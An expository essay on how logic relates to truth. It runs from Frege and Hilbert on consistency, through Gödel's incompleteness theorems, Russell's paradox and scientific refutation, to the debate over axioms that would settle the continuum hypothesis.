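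Frege objected that consistency can't show that anything exists. He imagined three axioms saying that a being A is intelligent, omnipresent and omnipotent. Even if the axioms are consistent, there may be no such being. Hilbert would presumably have agreed about cases outside mathematics. An algebraist may be satisfied with any structure in which every equation has a root, but someone looking for Maria needs axioms that are true in the actual world.

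Frege may also have had a stricter idea of consistency. The encyclopedia illustrates it with the sentences "Jones had a nightmare" and "Jones didn't have a dream". They pass Hilbert's test because both are true if "Jones" stands for the number 7, "had a nightmare" means "is prime" and "had a dream" means "is greater than 12". But a nightmare is a kind of dream, so the sentences can't both be true with their ordinary meanings. Adding the axiom "everyone who has a nightmare has a dream" would make the contradiction derivable. Hilbert's test therefore detects a conflict only if the axioms include enough of what the words mean.

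Frege was right that true axioms must be consistent, but this helps only people who already know their axioms are true. He believed the axioms of his own logical system were true until Russell showed they were inconsistent.

### Hyperbolic geometry inside a circle

Hilbert's method works well for a problem about parallel lines. In Euclid's geometry, if a point is not on a line, exactly one line through the point never meets the original line. For centuries mathematicians tried to prove this from Euclid's other axioms. Hyperbolic geometry keeps the other axioms but allows more than one such line.

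Mathematicians can show that hyperbolic geometry is consistent by drawing a circle in the Euclidean plane and giving the geometric words new meanings. Dean describes this model, which is named after the mathematician Henri Poincaré.

- A "point" is a point inside the circle.
- A "line" is the part inside the circle of either a diameter or another circle that crosses the original one at right angles.
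- "Length" is what one would measure with a ruler that shrinks as it approaches the edge, so that no number of ruler-lengths ever reaches the edge.

Angles keep their usual size. With these meanings, every axiom of hyperbolic geometry becomes a Euclidean theorem about circles. Suppose someone derived a contradiction from the hyperbolic axioms. We could replace the geometric words in each line of the derivation with their new meanings, and it would still be valid, because its validity doesn't depend on what "point" and "line" mean. But its premises would now be Euclidean theorems, so Euclidean geometry would be inconsistent too. Hyperbolic geometry is therefore consistent if Euclidean geometry is. Hilbert used the same method to show that Euclidean geometry is consistent if the theory of real numbers is, by letting "point" mean a pair of numbers.

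In Euclidean geometry the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, but in hyperbolic geometry they add up to less, by an amount proportional to the triangle's area. For example, a triangle might have one corner at the centre of the circle and the other two halfway along two perpendicular radii. The sides along the radii meet at 90°. The third side is an arc that bends towards the centre, so it meets each radius at about 31° instead of the 45° of a straight side. The angles add up to about 152°. If the two outer corners are only a tenth of the way along the radii, the sum is about 178.9°. Small triangles are almost Euclidean, so surveyors could live in a hyperbolic space for a long time without noticing.

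### Measuring space

Logic can't determine which geometry fits physical space, since both are consistent if either is. In *Geometry and Experience*, Einstein (1922) distinguished two kinds of geometry. In "purely axiomatic geometry", words like "point" have no content apart from the axioms. "Practical geometry" adds a claim about the world, such as that solid bodies can be arranged in the ways Euclid's geometry allows. This makes geometry a branch of physics, and only experience can show whether that claim is true.

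Einstein illustrated this with paper discs. On a flat table, six equal discs fit exactly around a seventh, six fit around each of those, and the pattern can continue forever. On a globe, the pattern eventually breaks down. Creatures confined to the globe's surface could therefore use discs to find out that it isn't a Euclidean plane.

Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that space near the Sun is not quite Euclidean. It predicts that starlight that just grazes the Sun will bend by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). About half of this comes from the curvature of space. If light fell under Newton's law of gravity in Euclidean space, it would bend by only the other half, about 0.87 arcseconds.

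British astronomers tested this in May 1919 by photographing stars near the Sun during a total eclipse. Their best photographs, from Sobral in Brazil, gave 1.98 arcseconds, with a probable error of 0.12. Photographs from the island of Príncipe gave 1.61, with a probable error of 0.30. A second telescope at Sobral gave about 0.93, close to the Newtonian value, but its images were out of focus, so the astronomers gave them little weight. The eclipse alone was not overwhelming evidence, but later radio measurements have confirmed Einstein's value far more precisely.

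Poincaré had argued that no measurement could force anyone to give up Euclidean geometry, because experience tests geometry and physics only together. The circle's inhabitants, for example, could say that they live in a hyperbolic space with rigid rulers, or that they live in a Euclidean disc where rulers shrink near the edge. Both descriptions fit every measurement they could make. Einstein thought Poincaré was right in principle, but that physicists still had to treat measuring rods as basic because they did not yet know enough to explain how rods behave.

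Even if Poincaré is right, measurement rules out some combinations. The inhabitants of the circle would be wrong to say that their space is Euclidean and their rulers are rigid, although the two claims are consistent with each other.

### A consistent arithmetic with a false theorem

Some consistent axioms are false even of the ordinary numbers, although everyone seems to mean the same thing by "0, 1, 2 and so on", whereas "line" in geometry can mean many things.

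Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order system for the natural numbers. Under its axioms, 0 is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and addition and multiplication follow the usual rules. PA also has an axiom of mathematical induction for every property its language can express.

Gödel turned claims about proofs into claims about numbers. He gave every sentence and every finite sequence of sentences a code number, so one can check whether a sequence is a proof by calculating with its code. "PA is consistent" then becomes the claim that no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA. Logicians write this claim as Con(PA).

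In 1931 Gödel published a proof that PA can't prove Con(PA), assuming that PA is consistent. Suppose we add the axiom "not Con(PA)" to PA and call the new system PA*. If PA* were inconsistent, "not Con(PA)" would lead to a contradiction in PA, so PA could prove Con(PA). Since it can't, PA* is consistent. But one of its theorems is that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA, and there is no such number.

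PA* never produces an example. For each particular number, it can prove by calculation that the number is not the code of such a proof. Its models contain the ordinary numbers and also extra "numbers" larger than all of them, one of which meets the formal definition of a code. This extra number doesn't correspond to any proof that someone could write down, because proofs are finite. Since PA* contains all the axioms of PA, it can also prove that PA* itself is inconsistent, and this theorem is false too.

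### Do axioms only pick out a subject?

Someone could defend PA* by saying that it correctly describes these strange structures. *Logical Pinpointing* (Yudkowsky, 2012) treats axioms as a way to establish what we are talking about. In it, a speaker tries to explain numbers to an imaginary logician who has never heard of them. The speaker begins by saying that 0 is a number and that every number has a successor. The logician suggests that there might be only two numbers, each the successor of the other. The speaker rules this out by adding that 0 is not a successor and that different numbers have different successors. But there could still be a separate chain of numbers with no beginning or end.

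Second-order logic solves this problem because it allows a single axiom of induction for all properties, whether or not the language can express them. One such property is belonging to the chain that starts at 0. The number 0 has it, and if a number has it, so does its successor. By induction every number has it, so there are no other chains. All models of these axioms have the same structure. Yudkowsky concludes that we need the axioms to talk about numbers "as opposed to something else", and that they are not questionable assumptions about numbers.

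Whether anything in the world fits the axioms is a separate question, as it was for Einstein. Apples in a bowl behave like numbers, so two apples and two more make four. Clouds don't, because two clouds that collide can form one bigger cloud.

One commenter objected that this replaces the question "what is a number?" with "what is a property?" Yudkowsky replied that he was assuming every collection of numbers has a corresponding property. The commenter then asked what "any collection" meant. Yudkowsky asked how anyone could describe the supposed ambiguity without already relying on second-order logic. This is a fair challenge to someone who claims the words are ambiguous, but it doesn't explain what "any collection" means.

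Landsburg (2012), in *Accounting for Numbers*, made a similar objection. The proof that the second-order axioms describe only one structure relies on set theory, so Yudkowsky has explained numbers only by taking sets for granted, and Landsburg finds sets no easier to understand. He prefers to say that numbers exist independently of us and that we perceive them directly by intuition. Computers can check proofs that use certain second-order rules, though Landsburg says they can't check any second-order proofs. But second-order logic has no complete system of proof, so even if the axioms determine every truth about numbers, we can't always derive those truths from them.

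Second-order arithmetic also provides a counterexample to Hilbert's principle. If the second-order axioms are consistent, their rules still can't derive a contradiction after we add the claim that the axioms are inconsistent, for the same reason as before. This time, though, if "every property" covers every collection, the expanded axioms have no model, so they aren't true of anything. The original axioms are true only of the structure of the ordinary numbers, where the added claim is false. Dean connects this observation with an argument that Gödel outlined in 1930.

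PA* does have models, so whether it is false depends on what people use it for. Suppose someone programs a computer to derive the theorems of PA one after another and stop if it finds a contradiction. A person who relied on PA* would expect the computer to stop eventually. If PA is consistent, it never will, though no finite wait could prove this person wrong.

### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

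Gödel's theorems limit what people can prove even from true axioms. They apply to consistent systems that contain some arithmetic and whose axioms and rules a mechanical procedure can recognise. According to the first incompleteness theorem, every such system has a sentence that it can neither prove nor refute. Seven axioms for successor, addition and multiplication are enough arithmetic for the theorem to apply, even without induction.

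The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines the proof for an arbitrary system F of this kind.

1. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G such that F proves "G if and only if no number is the code of a proof of G in F".
2. Suppose F proved G. Then some number would be the code of that proof. F could verify this by calculation, and would therefore also prove "not G". So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
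3. It follows that no number is the code of a proof of G in F, so G is true.
4. Suppose F proved "not G". Then F would prove that some number is the code of a proof of G, even though it could also prove, for each particular number, that this number is not.

Step 4 doesn't produce a contradiction in F, so Gödel had to assume that F is free of this kind of error. PA* does have such an error, and it refutes its own G. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a more complicated sentence that doesn't require the extra assumption. Even PA* can neither prove nor refute its own version of Rosser's sentence.

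The second incompleteness theorem is that F can't prove its own consistency. (This requires F to include a little more arithmetic than the first theorem does.) F can carry out the reasoning in step 2, so it can prove "if F is consistent, then G". If it could also prove that it is consistent, it could prove G, which is impossible.

A system's proof of its own consistency would not be very reassuring, since an inconsistent classical system can prove everything, including that it is consistent. The theorem was more damaging to Hilbert's plans. He had shown that geometry is consistent if the theory of the real numbers is, and in 1900 he called for a direct proof that the theory of the real numbers is consistent. He later hoped to prove the consistency of all of mathematics by very elementary methods. If PA can express those methods, they can't even prove that PA is consistent. Gerhard Gentzen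 did prove the consistency of PA in 1936, but he needed a form of induction that goes beyond PA, and someone who doubts PA may well doubt this induction too.

G is unprovable in F, but it has a one-line proof in the system made by adding G to F as an axiom. If the new system is consistent, it has its own unprovable sentence, and so does every consistent system made by adding more recognisable axioms.

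G itself is of little interest outside logic, but PA also fails to prove some ordinary mathematics. One example concerns a sequence that can start from any positive whole number. Write the number as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Then write the result in the same way using powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, subtract 1 again, and so on. Starting from 3, this gives 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, it begins 4, 26, 41, 60, and the number of steps it takes to reach 0 has over 100 million digits. Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that the sequence reaches 0 from every starting number. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris published a proof that PA can't prove this.

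Some subjects, unlike the full arithmetic of the natural numbers, have complete axioms, which prove or refute every sentence in their language. Alfred Tarski found such axioms for first-order Euclidean geometry. They also exist for the arithmetic of the real numbers, and for the natural numbers with addition but no multiplication. Complete axioms can still be false of the world, and some theorems of Tarski's geometry are false of the space around the Sun. PA's theorems, by contrast, are true of the natural numbers, but PA leaves some questions about them open.

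### Truth is harder to define than proof

Although Gödel's method lets us define "theorem of PA" within arithmetic, Tarski proved that we cannot define "true sentence of arithmetic" there. Suppose some arithmetical formula applied to exactly the codes of the true sentences. The method that produces G would then give us a sentence L that is true if and only if the formula does not apply to L's code. L would then be true if and only if it was not true, so there is no such formula.

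Arithmetic can define the theorems of PA but not the truths of arithmetic, so they can't be the same sentences. This gives another proof that PA is incomplete if all its theorems are true. Gödel first discovered incompleteness in roughly this way, but he avoided truth when he published his theorems because many philosophers around him distrusted the concept.

We can define a set of sentences without being able to list its members or tell whether a given sentence belongs to it. The table compares four sets, assuming that PA is consistent.

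| Set of sentences | Can a procedure recognise every member and non-member? | Can a procedure list them? | Can arithmetic define them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms of PA | yes | yes | yes |
| Theorems of PA | no | yes | yes |
| Sentences that PA can't prove | no | no | yes |
| Truths of arithmetic | no | no | no |

A computer can list the theorems of PA by checking every possible proof in turn. Every theorem will eventually appear, but a sentence that hasn't appeared yet may still be a theorem the computer hasn't reached.

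People can still talk about arithmetical truth in a richer language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* (2005) describes systems that add the word "true" to PA, with axioms for using it. The simplest axioms, one for each arithmetical sentence, have the form "'2 + 2 = 4' is true if and only if 2 + 2 = 4", and they don't prove anything new about numbers. Stronger axioms include general principles, such as that "A and B" is true if and only if A and B are both true. With induction for sentences that contain "true", they prove that every theorem of PA is true, and therefore that PA is consistent. But the richer system can't define truth for its own language, and it has unprovable sentences of its own.

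### What reflection principles add

Anyone who trusts PA presumably accepts every sentence of the form "if PA proves A, then A", called a reflection principle. PA can't prove all of these sentences, because proving the one where A is 0 = 1 would give a proof of its own consistency. In 1955 Martin Löb published a proof that PA proves "if PA proves A, then A" exactly when it proves A.

Adding reflection principles as new axioms therefore makes PA stronger. Under one useful version, if PA can prove for each number separately that it has a certain property, then every number has that property. Goodstein's theorem follows from this principle. For any particular starting number, PA can prove that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, and it can also prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. The reflection principle then lets us conclude that every Goodstein sequence reaches 0, which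 PA can't prove on its own.

The new system has its own reflection principles, which one can also add, and so on. One can then combine all these systems and continue from there. Alan Turing studied a similar process that adds consistency claims. Walsh (2021), in *On the hierarchy of natural theories*, explains Turing's result that such a process can prove any true sentence of the form "every number has property P", as long as one can check P for each number by calculation. Turing wrote that the theorem was "of no value", although it seems to overcome incompleteness for a large class of sentences.

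A simplified version shows why. We can describe a set of axioms as "the axioms of PA, plus 0 = 1 if there is a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem". There is no counterexample, so these are just the axioms of PA. If we add the claim that the axioms described this way are consistent, Fermat's Last Theorem follows immediately, because a counterexample would make 0 = 1 an axiom. But to know that this claim is safe to add, we must already know that Fermat's Last Theorem is true.

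In 1962 Solomon Feferman proved that repeatedly adding the stronger reflection principles can yield every truth of arithmetic. His result depends in a similar way on how one describes the process. No procedure can pick out suitable descriptions for all the truths without letting in bad ones, because it could then list all the truths of arithmetic, which is impossible. *Feferman's completeness theorem* (2024) calls his result negative, because it rules out measuring a sentence's strength by how many times one has to add reflection principles to prove it.

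Reflection helps people work out what they are committed to when they trust a system, but it also carries over their mistakes. For example, one reflection principle for PA* is "if PA* proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". PA* already proves that PA* proves 0 = 1, so adding this principle makes it inconsistent.

### Using every truth as an axiom

If we take all the truths of arithmetic as axioms, we can prove every one of them and no falsehoods. Each truth then has a one-line proof, which states it and gives "axiom" as the reason. But to check that the line is an axiom, we must find out whether it is true. As Landsburg points out, this is why formal systems must have axioms that we can recognise mechanically.

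No procedure can even list these axioms. If one could, we could use it to settle any arithmetical statement A by waiting for A or "not A" to appear on the list. The list would also give us a complete system of the kind that Gödel proved impossible.

So the right axioms are enough to yield every truth if they can be any set at all. But if people have to be able to write the axioms down, or program a computer to produce them, no choice of axioms yields every truth of arithmetic. This gives no reason to distrust the axioms they have. If the axioms of PA are true of the numbers, so are all its theorems, even though they don't include every truth.

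Because no list of axioms yields every truth, choosing axioms is never finished, and logic doesn't make the choice. Both Con(PA) and its negation are consistent with PA, though only one of them is true. In practice, mathematicians haven't had to choose between equally plausible but conflicting systems of arithmetic. Walsh reports that the systems they study for their own sake, unlike those that logicians construct as counterexamples, can almost always be ranked by strength. The set theorist John Steel observed that the stronger ones also prove the arithmetical theorems of the weaker ones, even when the systems come from quite different ideas about sets. Logicians don't know why. It could be a fact about well-motivated axioms, or people may have studied too few examples. Nobody has defined such "natural" systems precisely enough to prove anything about them in general.

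## How false axioms are exposed and true ones supported

Logic doesn't determine which axioms to adopt, but it can show that a particular choice was wrong. Someone who thinks logic favours truth can appeal to this. Deduction may work as readily from false axioms as from true ones, but false axioms can lead to conclusions that give people a reason to drop them. For example, Gottlob Frege spent much of his career on a system whose axioms turned out to imply a contradiction.

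### Russell's paradox

In Frege's system, every concept, such as "is a teacup", has an extension, which is roughly the collection of things the concept applies to. Frege treated extensions as objects, so one can ask whether a concept applies to its own extension. His Basic Law V is about when two extensions are the same:

- The extension of F is the extension of G if and only if F and G apply to exactly the same things.

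Frege took this to be a law of logic, though he later admitted that it had never seemed as evident to him as his other axioms. Stating the contradiction that Bertrand Russell found in 1901 requires one definition. An object is R if it is the extension of some concept that doesn't apply to it. The extension of "is a teacup" is R, because a collection of teacups is not a teacup. Let r be the extension of R.

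1. Suppose r is R. Then r is the extension of some concept F that doesn't apply to r. (definition of R)
2. F and R have the same extension, r, so they apply to exactly the same things. (Basic Law V)
3. F doesn't apply to r, so R doesn't either. This contradicts line 1, so r is not R.
4. But then r is the extension of a concept, R, that doesn't apply to it. So r is R. (definition of R)

Lines 3 and 4 contradict each other. The derivation doesn't use excluded middle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell's Paradox* points out, so intuitionists can't avoid the contradiction. Graham Priest, who accepts some contradictions, can accept this one. For almost everyone else, a few lines of logic refuted Frege's axioms without any observation of the world.

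Russell wrote to Frege about the contradiction in June 1902, when the second volume of Frege's main work was in press. Frege replied that Basic Law V seemed to be false. The contradiction showed that he had to give something up, but not that it had to be Basic Law V. The derivation also assumes that the definition of R picks out a concept, even though that definition mentions all concepts. In 1987 Terence Parsons published a proof that Basic Law V is consistent in a first-order system, which can't generalise over concepts in this way.

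Russell later sorted things into levels, so that nobody can meaningfully ask whether a collection belongs to itself. Ernst Zermelo let a condition define a set only by selecting members of an existing set. Under this rule, Russell's reasoning proves that no set contains everything, which is surprising but not contradictory. Logicians can still derive Frege's arithmetic without Basic Law V, using the principle that two concepts have the same number exactly when their instances can be paired one to one.

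Frege tried his own repair, proposing that two concepts have the same extension exactly when they apply to the same objects, except possibly those extensions themselves. Suppose there are exactly two objects, a and b. If one concept had the extension a and another had b, there would be no other object on which they could differ, so by the new law their extensions would be the same. Every concept must therefore have the same extension, say a, and no two concepts can differ on b. This is false, because "is b" applies to b and "is not b" doesn't.

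The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's and Russell's Ways Out of the Paradox* reports a proof by Roy Cook that Frege's new law can hold only if there is at most one object. Frege's system already contained two, the True and the False, so adding the law made the system inconsistent again. The law is consistent on its own because it holds in a world with a single object. Logic alone therefore can't refute it, but finding two objects is enough to show that it is false.

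### How few false axioms are contradictory

Most false axioms are like Frege's repair in this respect. Only one of the eight false propositions about Maria is a contradiction, so a consistency test catches only that one. With ten simple sentences, there are about 9 × 10³⁰⁷ false propositions, and still only one is a contradiction.

Within classical logic, the test never rejects true axioms, whatever the world is like. Logic therefore does favour truth, though only very slightly, whether or not anyone has chosen good premises. Contradictions between axioms and observations are much more useful.

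### When a prediction fails

The axioms about Maria, "H or O" and "not H", entail that she is in the office. If a friend rings the office and learns that she isn't there, the axioms can't both be true, but the friend can't tell from the call which is false. "Not H" is false if she is at home, and "H or O" is false if she is somewhere else, such as on a train. The friend is also assuming that whoever answered the phone looked properly.

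Karl Popper argued in 1934 that scientists should propose theories that observation could refute, and then try to refute them. No number of black ravens proves that all ravens are black, but one white raven refutes it. The physicist Pierre Duhem had already pointed out in 1906, though, that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone, because deriving a prediction also takes assumptions about instruments and other theories. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is wrong. W. V. Quine extended the point to all of a person's beliefs, which is why he thought even the laws of logic were open to revision.

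Astronomers have responded to the same kind of failed prediction in opposite ways. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path Newton's laws predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the laws and dropped the assumption that astronomers knew of all the planets. In 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated. When Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the prediction, Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein explained the discrepancy by replacing Newton's law of gravity.

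The logic was the same in both cases. Popper answered Duhem with a rule of conduct that scientists may rescue a theory by changing another assumption only if the change makes their theories easier to test. Both of Le Verrier's proposals satisfied this rule, because astronomers could look for the planets he predicted. The rule doesn't identify the false premise in advance, but it means further observations can help find it.

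### Ten yes-or-no facts

If each theory is a complete description of the facts, any mismatch refutes it, so it is easier to avoid the question of which axiom to blame. Suppose there are ten independent yes-or-no facts. They allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete descriptions, exactly one of which is true. Each correct observation of a new fact rules out half of the remaining descriptions.

| Facts observed | Descriptions left | False ones among them |
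|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 512 | 511 |
| 4 | 64 | 63 |
| 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

After seven observations, logic has helped to eliminate 1,016 descriptions, all of them false. The true description cannot be eliminated, and the chance of picking it at random has risen from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 8. But seven of the remaining eight are false, and no observation so far contradicts them.

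These eight descriptions don't help predict the eighth fact either, because the answer is yes in four of them and no in the other four. Predicting it without looking requires an assumption that connects the facts, such as "the eighth answer is the same as the first". If this assumption is true, it removes four more false descriptions and gives the right prediction, but if it is false, it removes the true description and leaves four false ones.

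A mistaken observation does the same damage. If someone records one of the seven answers wrongly, logic eliminates the true description along with 1,015 false ones, and all eight survivors are false. The calculation doesn't reveal the error. So elimination favours truth only to the extent that the observations are accurate. In practice, people's observations are usually more accurate than their guesses would be, which makes elimination a powerful method, but that accuracy doesn't come from logic.

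In most of science, the list of facts is endless. However many points a physicist plots on a graph, infinitely many curves pass through all of them. Scientists can reject theories that contradict the facts, but to choose among the theories that remain they need something else, such as evidence that makes one theory more probable without refuting its rivals.

### Believing axioms because of their consequences

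Mathematicians can't observe sets or numbers, but they are surer of some statements than of others. In March 1907 Russell gave a talk to the Cambridge Mathematical Club about proofs of 2 + 2 = 4 from the axioms of logic. Such proofs seem absurd, he said, because the conclusion is more certain than the premises. But they show that 2 + 2 = 4 follows from the premises, and people have a reason to believe premises that lead to things already known to be true. Russell called this the regressive method and compared it to the way physicists discover general laws.

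Patton (2017), in *Russell's Method of Analysis and the Axioms of Mathematics*, traces similar ideas to the logician William Stanley Jevons, who in 1874 described induction as deduction in reverse. One guesses a law, derives its consequences and compares them with the facts. As a rule of inference this would be modus morons, which doesn't preserve truth. Russell knew this. In *Principia Mathematica*, he and Alfred North Whitehead wrote that the reason for accepting an axiom is "always largely inductive", and they set three conditions:

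- Many nearly certain propositions follow from the axiom.
- There is no equally plausible way for those propositions to be true if the axiom is false.
- Nothing that is probably false follows from it.

The middle condition matters most because false axioms have many true consequences. PA*, the system from the previous section that adds "PA is inconsistent" to the axioms of arithmetic, also proves that 2 + 2 = 4. Its theorem that PA is inconsistent is false and so violates the last condition, but only people who already believe that PA is consistent can tell.

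Russell thought the paradox was consistent with this view. Boyle's law of gases is only approximately true, so a good physical theory should imply that it holds only approximately. He likewise considered Frege's axioms a first approximation and expected the correct ones to be very similar.

The method also revealed axioms that people had been using without realizing it. In the summer of 1904, Russell was checking Whitehead's proof that, given any collection of non-empty groups with no members in common, there is a set with exactly one member from each. He found that an earlier step had assumed this claim. He looked for another proof, failed, and came to treat the claim as an axiom. It is a version of what mathematicians now call the axiom of choice.

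Other axioms supported in this way fared worse. *Principia* needed an "axiom of reducibility" to recover ordinary mathematics, and defended it by its consequences. The second edition, in 1925, expressed dissatisfaction with this purely practical justification. Around the same time, Frank Ramsey argued that a simpler theory of levels could do without the axiom. In Russell's terms, the consequences could plausibly be true in another way.

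Kurt Gödel later distinguished two kinds of support, in passages that Muñoz Pérez (2025) quotes in *On a form of intrinsic optimism in Set Theory*. An axiom has intrinsic support if it follows from a better understanding of the concepts it contains. Gödel's example was the concept of a set as something formed by collecting things that are already there. This concept suggests that one can always go on collecting, which supports axioms under which ever larger sets exist.

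An axiom has extrinsic support if it is fruitful. By this Gödel meant especially that it makes it much easier to prove results that one can also prove without it. He thought an axiom could be so fruitful that people would have to accept it "at least in the same sense as any well-established physical theory".

### Looking for an axiom that settles the continuum hypothesis

Gödel wanted new axioms partly because the standard axioms of set theory, called ZFC, don't settle the continuum hypothesis (CH), which says that no infinite size lies between that of the natural numbers and that of the real numbers. He proved in 1937 that ZFC can't refute CH, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel*. He built a universe of sets, called L, in stages, admitting at each stage only sets definable from earlier ones. ZFC holds in L, and all of L's real numbers appear early enough for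 CH to hold too. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that ZFC can't prove CH either. He invented a method called forcing and used it to add so many new real numbers to a model of ZFC that an in-between size appeared.

Gödel denied that such proofs would make the question meaningless. He argued that if "set" has a definite meaning, CH must be true or false, and the axioms describe sets incompletely. Set theorists have since proposed many ways to complete the description. The table draws on a survey in Hamkins's *How the continuum hypothesis could have been a fundamental axiom* (2024).

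| Proposal | CH | Attraction |
|---|---|---|
| V = L: every set is in Gödel's universe L | true | makes the notion of a set precise |
| V = Ultimate L: a proposed extension of L | true | would combine the order of L with very large infinities |
| Forcing axioms | false, with one size in between | help to classify uncountable structures |
| Freiling's argument about darts | false | appeals to intuitions about randomness |
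| The usual large cardinal axioms | undecided | settle many other questions |

Chris Freiling's 1986 argument against CH is an attempt at intrinsic support. If CH is true, the real numbers can be arranged in an order in which each has no more predecessors than there are natural numbers. If two darts are thrown at random at the number line, then wherever the first lands, so few numbers precede it that the second will almost certainly land on a later one. But it shouldn't matter which dart is considered first, so the first should also almost certainly land on a later number than the second. Both can't happen, so Freiling concluded that CH is false. Critics answer that the probability of one dart landing on a later number than the other isn't well defined in such an order, so the intuition doesn't apply.

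Intuitions about sets have also changed over time. V = L first seemed to Gödel a natural completion of the axioms, but he later rejected it. The set theorist W. Hugh Woodin argued against CH for years before developing a case for it based on Ultimate L.

Large cardinal axioms assert that there are infinite sets so large that ZFC can't prove they exist. Deriving a contradiction can refute such an axiom. In 1971 Kenneth Kunen published a proof that a very strong one, proposed by William Reinhardt, is inconsistent with ZFC. The axioms that haven't been refuted have many connections with other parts of set theory, but Solomon Feferman objected that they aren't self-evident, as axioms should be. *The Limits of Arithmetical Pluralism* (2026) judges that even the extrinsic case for the largest of them is not yet conclusive.

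A result from October 2026 illustrates what these axioms can do for CH. The generalised continuum hypothesis extends CH to all infinite sets. Under it, no set is larger than a given infinite set but smaller than the collection of all that set's subsets. *The generalized continuum hypothesis above a strongly compact cardinal* (You, 2026) proves that if the hypothesis holds for all infinite sizes below a certain kind of large cardinal, it holds everywhere, which answers an old question of Woodin's. Mathematicians still have to assume the hypothesis for the sizes below that cardinal, and this includes assuming CH itself.

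Other recent work could weaken the case for Ultimate L. Juan Aguilera, Joan Bagaria and Philipp Lücke introduced "exacting" cardinals in 2024. If these exist, some sets can't be defined even using ordinals, the numbers that extend counting beyond the finite. Earlier large cardinals don't have this effect, according to *Large cardinals beyond HOD* (2025). In an abstract reproduced in *Large cardinals* (2025), the three report that if ZFC is consistent with an exacting cardinal above another kind, called an extendible cardinal, then two of Woodin's main conjectures are false, including the one behind Ultimate L.

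Bagaria told IFLScience, for *Oops newly discovered infinities might have broken the mathematical universe*, that many people had thought the other conjecture was probably true because of decades of work on models of large cardinals. This reasoning uses the regressive method, which has the usual weakness of induction. All those models contained the older kinds of large cardinals, so they were a poor sample if other kinds are possible. Woodin remains unconvinced and said "I don't buy it at all" in Quanta Magazine's *Is Mathematics Mostly Chaos or Mostly Order?* (2025), as quoted by (Roughly) Daily.

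### A history in which the hypothesis is an axiom

Joel David Hamkins thinks that nobody will settle the continuum hypothesis (CH) by finding a missing axiom that everyone recognises as true. Set theorists have worked for decades with models where CH holds and models where it fails, and both kinds seem to be legitimate universes of sets. If a new principle ruled out one kind, Hamkins argues, mathematicians would doubt the principle. He compares such a principle to a claim that only Brooklyn exists, made to people who have been to Manhattan. In his view, the answer to the CH question is the detailed knowledge of how CH holds in some universes and fails in others.

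Hamkins also describes how CH could have become an axiom. The founders of calculus reasoned with infinitely small quantities they couldn't properly explain. Suppose they had said a little more clearly that these quantities belong to a larger number system, the hyperreal numbers, which obeys the same laws as the real numbers and fills every gap between them. Mathematicians would have used the hyperreals for two centuries and then, around 1900, wanted axioms that describe exactly one such system, as they did for the real numbers.

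ZFC alone can't prove that there is just one such hyperreal system. Under a precise version of "fills every gap", there is just one of the smallest possible size if and only if CH is true. Mathematicians in this other history would therefore have adopted CH as necessary for calculus and seen Cohen's models without it as curiosities.

Hamkins acknowledges that the mathematicians in the story might not have needed CH. Even without it, one can prove that a particular hyperreal system fits inside all the others, so they might have settled on that one. He replies that there can be other natural candidates when CH is false, whereas under CH all the candidates are the same.

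The story weakens extrinsic support for axioms. If sensible mathematicians would have found CH indispensable after making the same discoveries in another order, then part of an axiom's apparent support comes from the order of discovery, which has nothing to do with whether the axiom is true. But the story doesn't show that CH is neither true nor false. People with a different history might also have discovered relativity much later, and light would still have bent around the Sun. Hamkins accepts that someone who believes in a single universe of sets could even treat the story as an argument that CH is true.

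An axiom's intrinsic support may depend on how much mathematicians rely on it. Hamkins suspects that once those mathematicians needed CH, they would have begun to find it intuitively right, because people are more easily persuaded that an axiom is true when they already depend on it.

### Does fruitfulness show truth?

One objection is that fruitfulness shows only that an axiom is useful. On Patton's reading, Russell himself came to think that mathematicians could accept some axioms because certain results need them, without believing that they are true. Pearce goes further and asks why, even if someone discovered a fact that made CH true, set theorists should adopt it. He regards mathematics as a tool for other inquiries, so he thinks usefulness is enough reason to adopt an axiom.

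The objection is clearly right if fruitfulness just means having many consequences, because Basic Law V is inconsistent and therefore implies every statement. Gödel's emphasis on consequences that people can check without the axiom is meant to deal with this. For example, in 1970 Donald Martin used a large cardinal axiom to prove that in a wide class of infinite games between two players, one player always has a winning strategy. In 1975 he published a proof from ZFC alone, confirming what was in effect a prediction of the axiom.

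But every axiom that is consistent with ZFC passes this kind of test. Suppose ZFC and the new axiom together entail C, and ZFC alone either proves or refutes C. If ZFC refuted C, the new axiom would contradict ZFC. So if the axiom is consistent with ZFC, ZFC must prove C. Passing many such tests is good evidence that an axiom is consistent, but a false axiom may be consistent too.

Merely counting shorter proofs doesn't separate true axioms from false ones either. Let B be a theorem of ZFC with a very long proof. Anyone who accepts CH can prove "CH or B" in two lines, and anyone who accepts its negation can prove "not CH or B" just as quickly. Gödel was thinking of more interesting theorems, but that test requires someone to judge which theorems matter.

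An axiom can be useful in arithmetic even if it is false. Suppose a claim has the form "every number has property P", where P can be checked by calculation. If the claim is false, some number is a counterexample, and any system with a little arithmetic can prove this by doing the calculation. So if such a system is consistent, every claim of this form that it proves is true. This holds even for PA*, which has a false axiom. Likewise, if a mathematician proves such a claim from a large cardinal axiom, the claim is true as long as the axiom is consistent with ZFC, whether or not any such cardinal exists.

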